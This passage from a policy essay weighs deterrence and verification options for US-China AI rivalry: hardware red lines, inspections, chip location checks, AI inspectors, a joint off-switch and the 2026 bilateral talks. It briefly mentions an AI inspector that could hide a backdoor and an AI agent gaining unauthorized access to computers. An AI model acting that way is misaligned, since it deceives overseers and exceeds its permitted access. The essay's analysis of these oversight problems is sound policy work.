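### Earlier and more visible red lines

MIRI accepts the idea of deterrence but wants states to act much earlier. Because a red line at intelligence recursion leaves little time to respond, its essay *Refining MAIM* suggests limits on advanced chip fabrication or on the computing power a state gathers in data centers. Outsiders can see a chip factory or a large cluster more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research.

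Such limits on hardware would also apply regardless of what a model can do, so no one would have to predict its capabilities. Developers often can't say in advance how capable their next model will be, and they can make a finished model more capable through further training or better tools.

A limit early enough to prevent superintelligence would also delay benefits from AI, such as better medical research. Both countries already have large clusters, so they would have to agree on a limit above what exists or dismantle some of them. They would also need to tighten the limit over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, then after two years the chips allowed at the start could achieve what would originally have taken eight times as many.

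Enforcement could affect other countries. For example, an attack on a chip factory in Taiwan to stop an American project would hurt Taiwan and nearly everyone who buys advanced chips. MIRI suggests combining threats with inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

### How inspection could replace sabotage

MAIM leaves AI projects visible and vulnerable to rivals. Inspection could let rivals see the projects while their owners kept them protected. It could therefore replace much of the spying that MAIM requires, and prevent some of the sabotage because governments would have fewer false alarms to act on.

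In an earlier example, a government's estimate of the chance that a rival's project was dangerous rose to 17 percent after a warning sign. Suppose an inspection would detect 90 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones. If the inspection flagged nothing, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent, too low to justify even the most effective covert operation in the earlier table. But if the rival could hide half of its dangerous projects at sites the inspectors never saw, the estimate would fall only to about 11 percent.

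Information alone may not stop a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these numbers a country still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if the other holds back, and if the other races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back.

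If one country holds back, a small penalty for racing would be enough to make restraint the better choice for the other. Each country would also need to know that the other was holding back, which it could check through inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement on mutual restraint against major powers. Sabotage could serve as the penalty, but so could sanctions or the loss of access to chips.

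*Chip location.* A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers away. This would reveal whether someone had moved chips to another country or gathered them at an undeclared site. It would not show what the chips were computing, and it would miss unregistered chips and any chip whose secret key someone had copied to another device. This method is probably the closest of the four to being ready for use. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software to help data-center operators monitor their chips, including their location. A system that a rival government could rely on would have to be compulsory and resist tampering by the chips' owner.

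Inspectors could visit AI data centers to count chips, measure power use and check whether the network is suitable for large training runs. The basic methods are familiar from arms control. International inspectors counted centrifuges at Natanz, for example. But data-center inspectors could miss undeclared sites, and a developer could change what its chips were doing after the inspectors left. Inspectors would also learn where a site was weakest, which would help a saboteur. Neither the United States nor China has announced that it will let the other inspect its AI data centers.

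*Confidential checks by AI.* *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, describes AI inspectors that would report only whether a project had kept to its limits. They could run inside a protected part of a computer and reveal an intelligence recursion, which a person counting chips would miss. They could still overlook work on other computers, accept false records or contain a hidden backdoor. Both governments would have to trust the same AI model. The inspected country would also control the building that housed the computer, and because commercial chips still lack protection against physical attack, this method is mainly a research idea.

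With a joint off-switch, AI chips would need a fresh permit every few days, signed by both rival governments, so either could stop a cluster by withholding its signature. This would let them enforce limits without malware or bombs, though the permits would reveal little about what a project was doing and unregistered chips would keep running. A government could also use its veto to cripple its rival's economy in a crisis, and a hacker who got into the permit system could stop every cluster at once. Requiring both governments to agree before a cluster stopped would keep either from abusing the switch, but a government determined to race could then refuse to stop its own clusters. No government has announced a joint off-switch for frontier clusters.

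Hendrycks and Khoja describe recent work on location checks and AI-assisted inspection as "early yet promising". Delaney recommends research on such methods whether one favors MAIM or an American race, because the methods would let governments choose a verified slowdown later.

### The options compared

The ratings in this table are judgments, and they assume that governments carry out each option competently.

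| Option | Protection against theft | Protection against surprise | Chance of slowing a race | Risk of war | Need for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exposure under MAIM | Weak against leading states, doubtful against others | Weak | Moderate if the threat is believable | Moderate, higher in a crisis | Some, because nobody can easily confirm that a rival has stayed vulnerable |
| Cyber hardening alone | Strong | Strong against hackers, weak against missiles | Low, apart from the cost of security | Lower with a calm rival, higher with a frightened one | None |
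| AGI Rideout | Strong if resilience includes better security | Strong | Low | Low if rivals see the measures as defensive | Little |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Strong | Strong | Low, because both sides keep investing | Low if progress is gradual | Moderate |
| Heavy retaliation | Weak against hidden thieves | Moderate against attackers who expect to be traced | Low | High if the threat fails | Little |
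| MIRI's earlier red lines | Weak, though there would be fewer dangerous models to steal | Weak | High if states enforce them | High unless the main powers agree to them | Moderate |
| Inspection of well-protected projects | Strong, apart from what inspectors learn | Strong | High if combined with limits and penalties | Low if both sides accept the results | High |

Combining inspection with strong security looks like the best option in every respect except that it requires trust, which is what the United States and China lack most. A government can begin with measures that need no agreement: protect models from criminals, keep backups in several places and pay for research on verification. These steps would help under almost any strategy, and they would not commit the government to hiding its main clusters or refusing inspectors later.

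### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When the United States and China began talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two governments did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

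On September 25, 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. It also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that China confirmed both but called the technology AI. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

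The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in November that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning. As of November 17, the next round of talks was still due.

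Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that a human must be involved before AI launches any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

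None of the published terms mentions attacks on AI infrastructure or forbids either country to sabotage the other's projects. The agreement on human control would not prevent sabotage, because people can order it. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with harm done by AI systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. He said both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would include deliberate attacks that use AI. That might cover an AI-run cyberattack on a data center, but not a missile strike or sabotage by a bribed engineer.

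The two governments could still use the channel if a training cluster failed and one of them suspected the other of causing it. But they would have to agree that suspected sabotage counts as an incident, and the victim would have to be willing to tell its main rival that the cluster was down.
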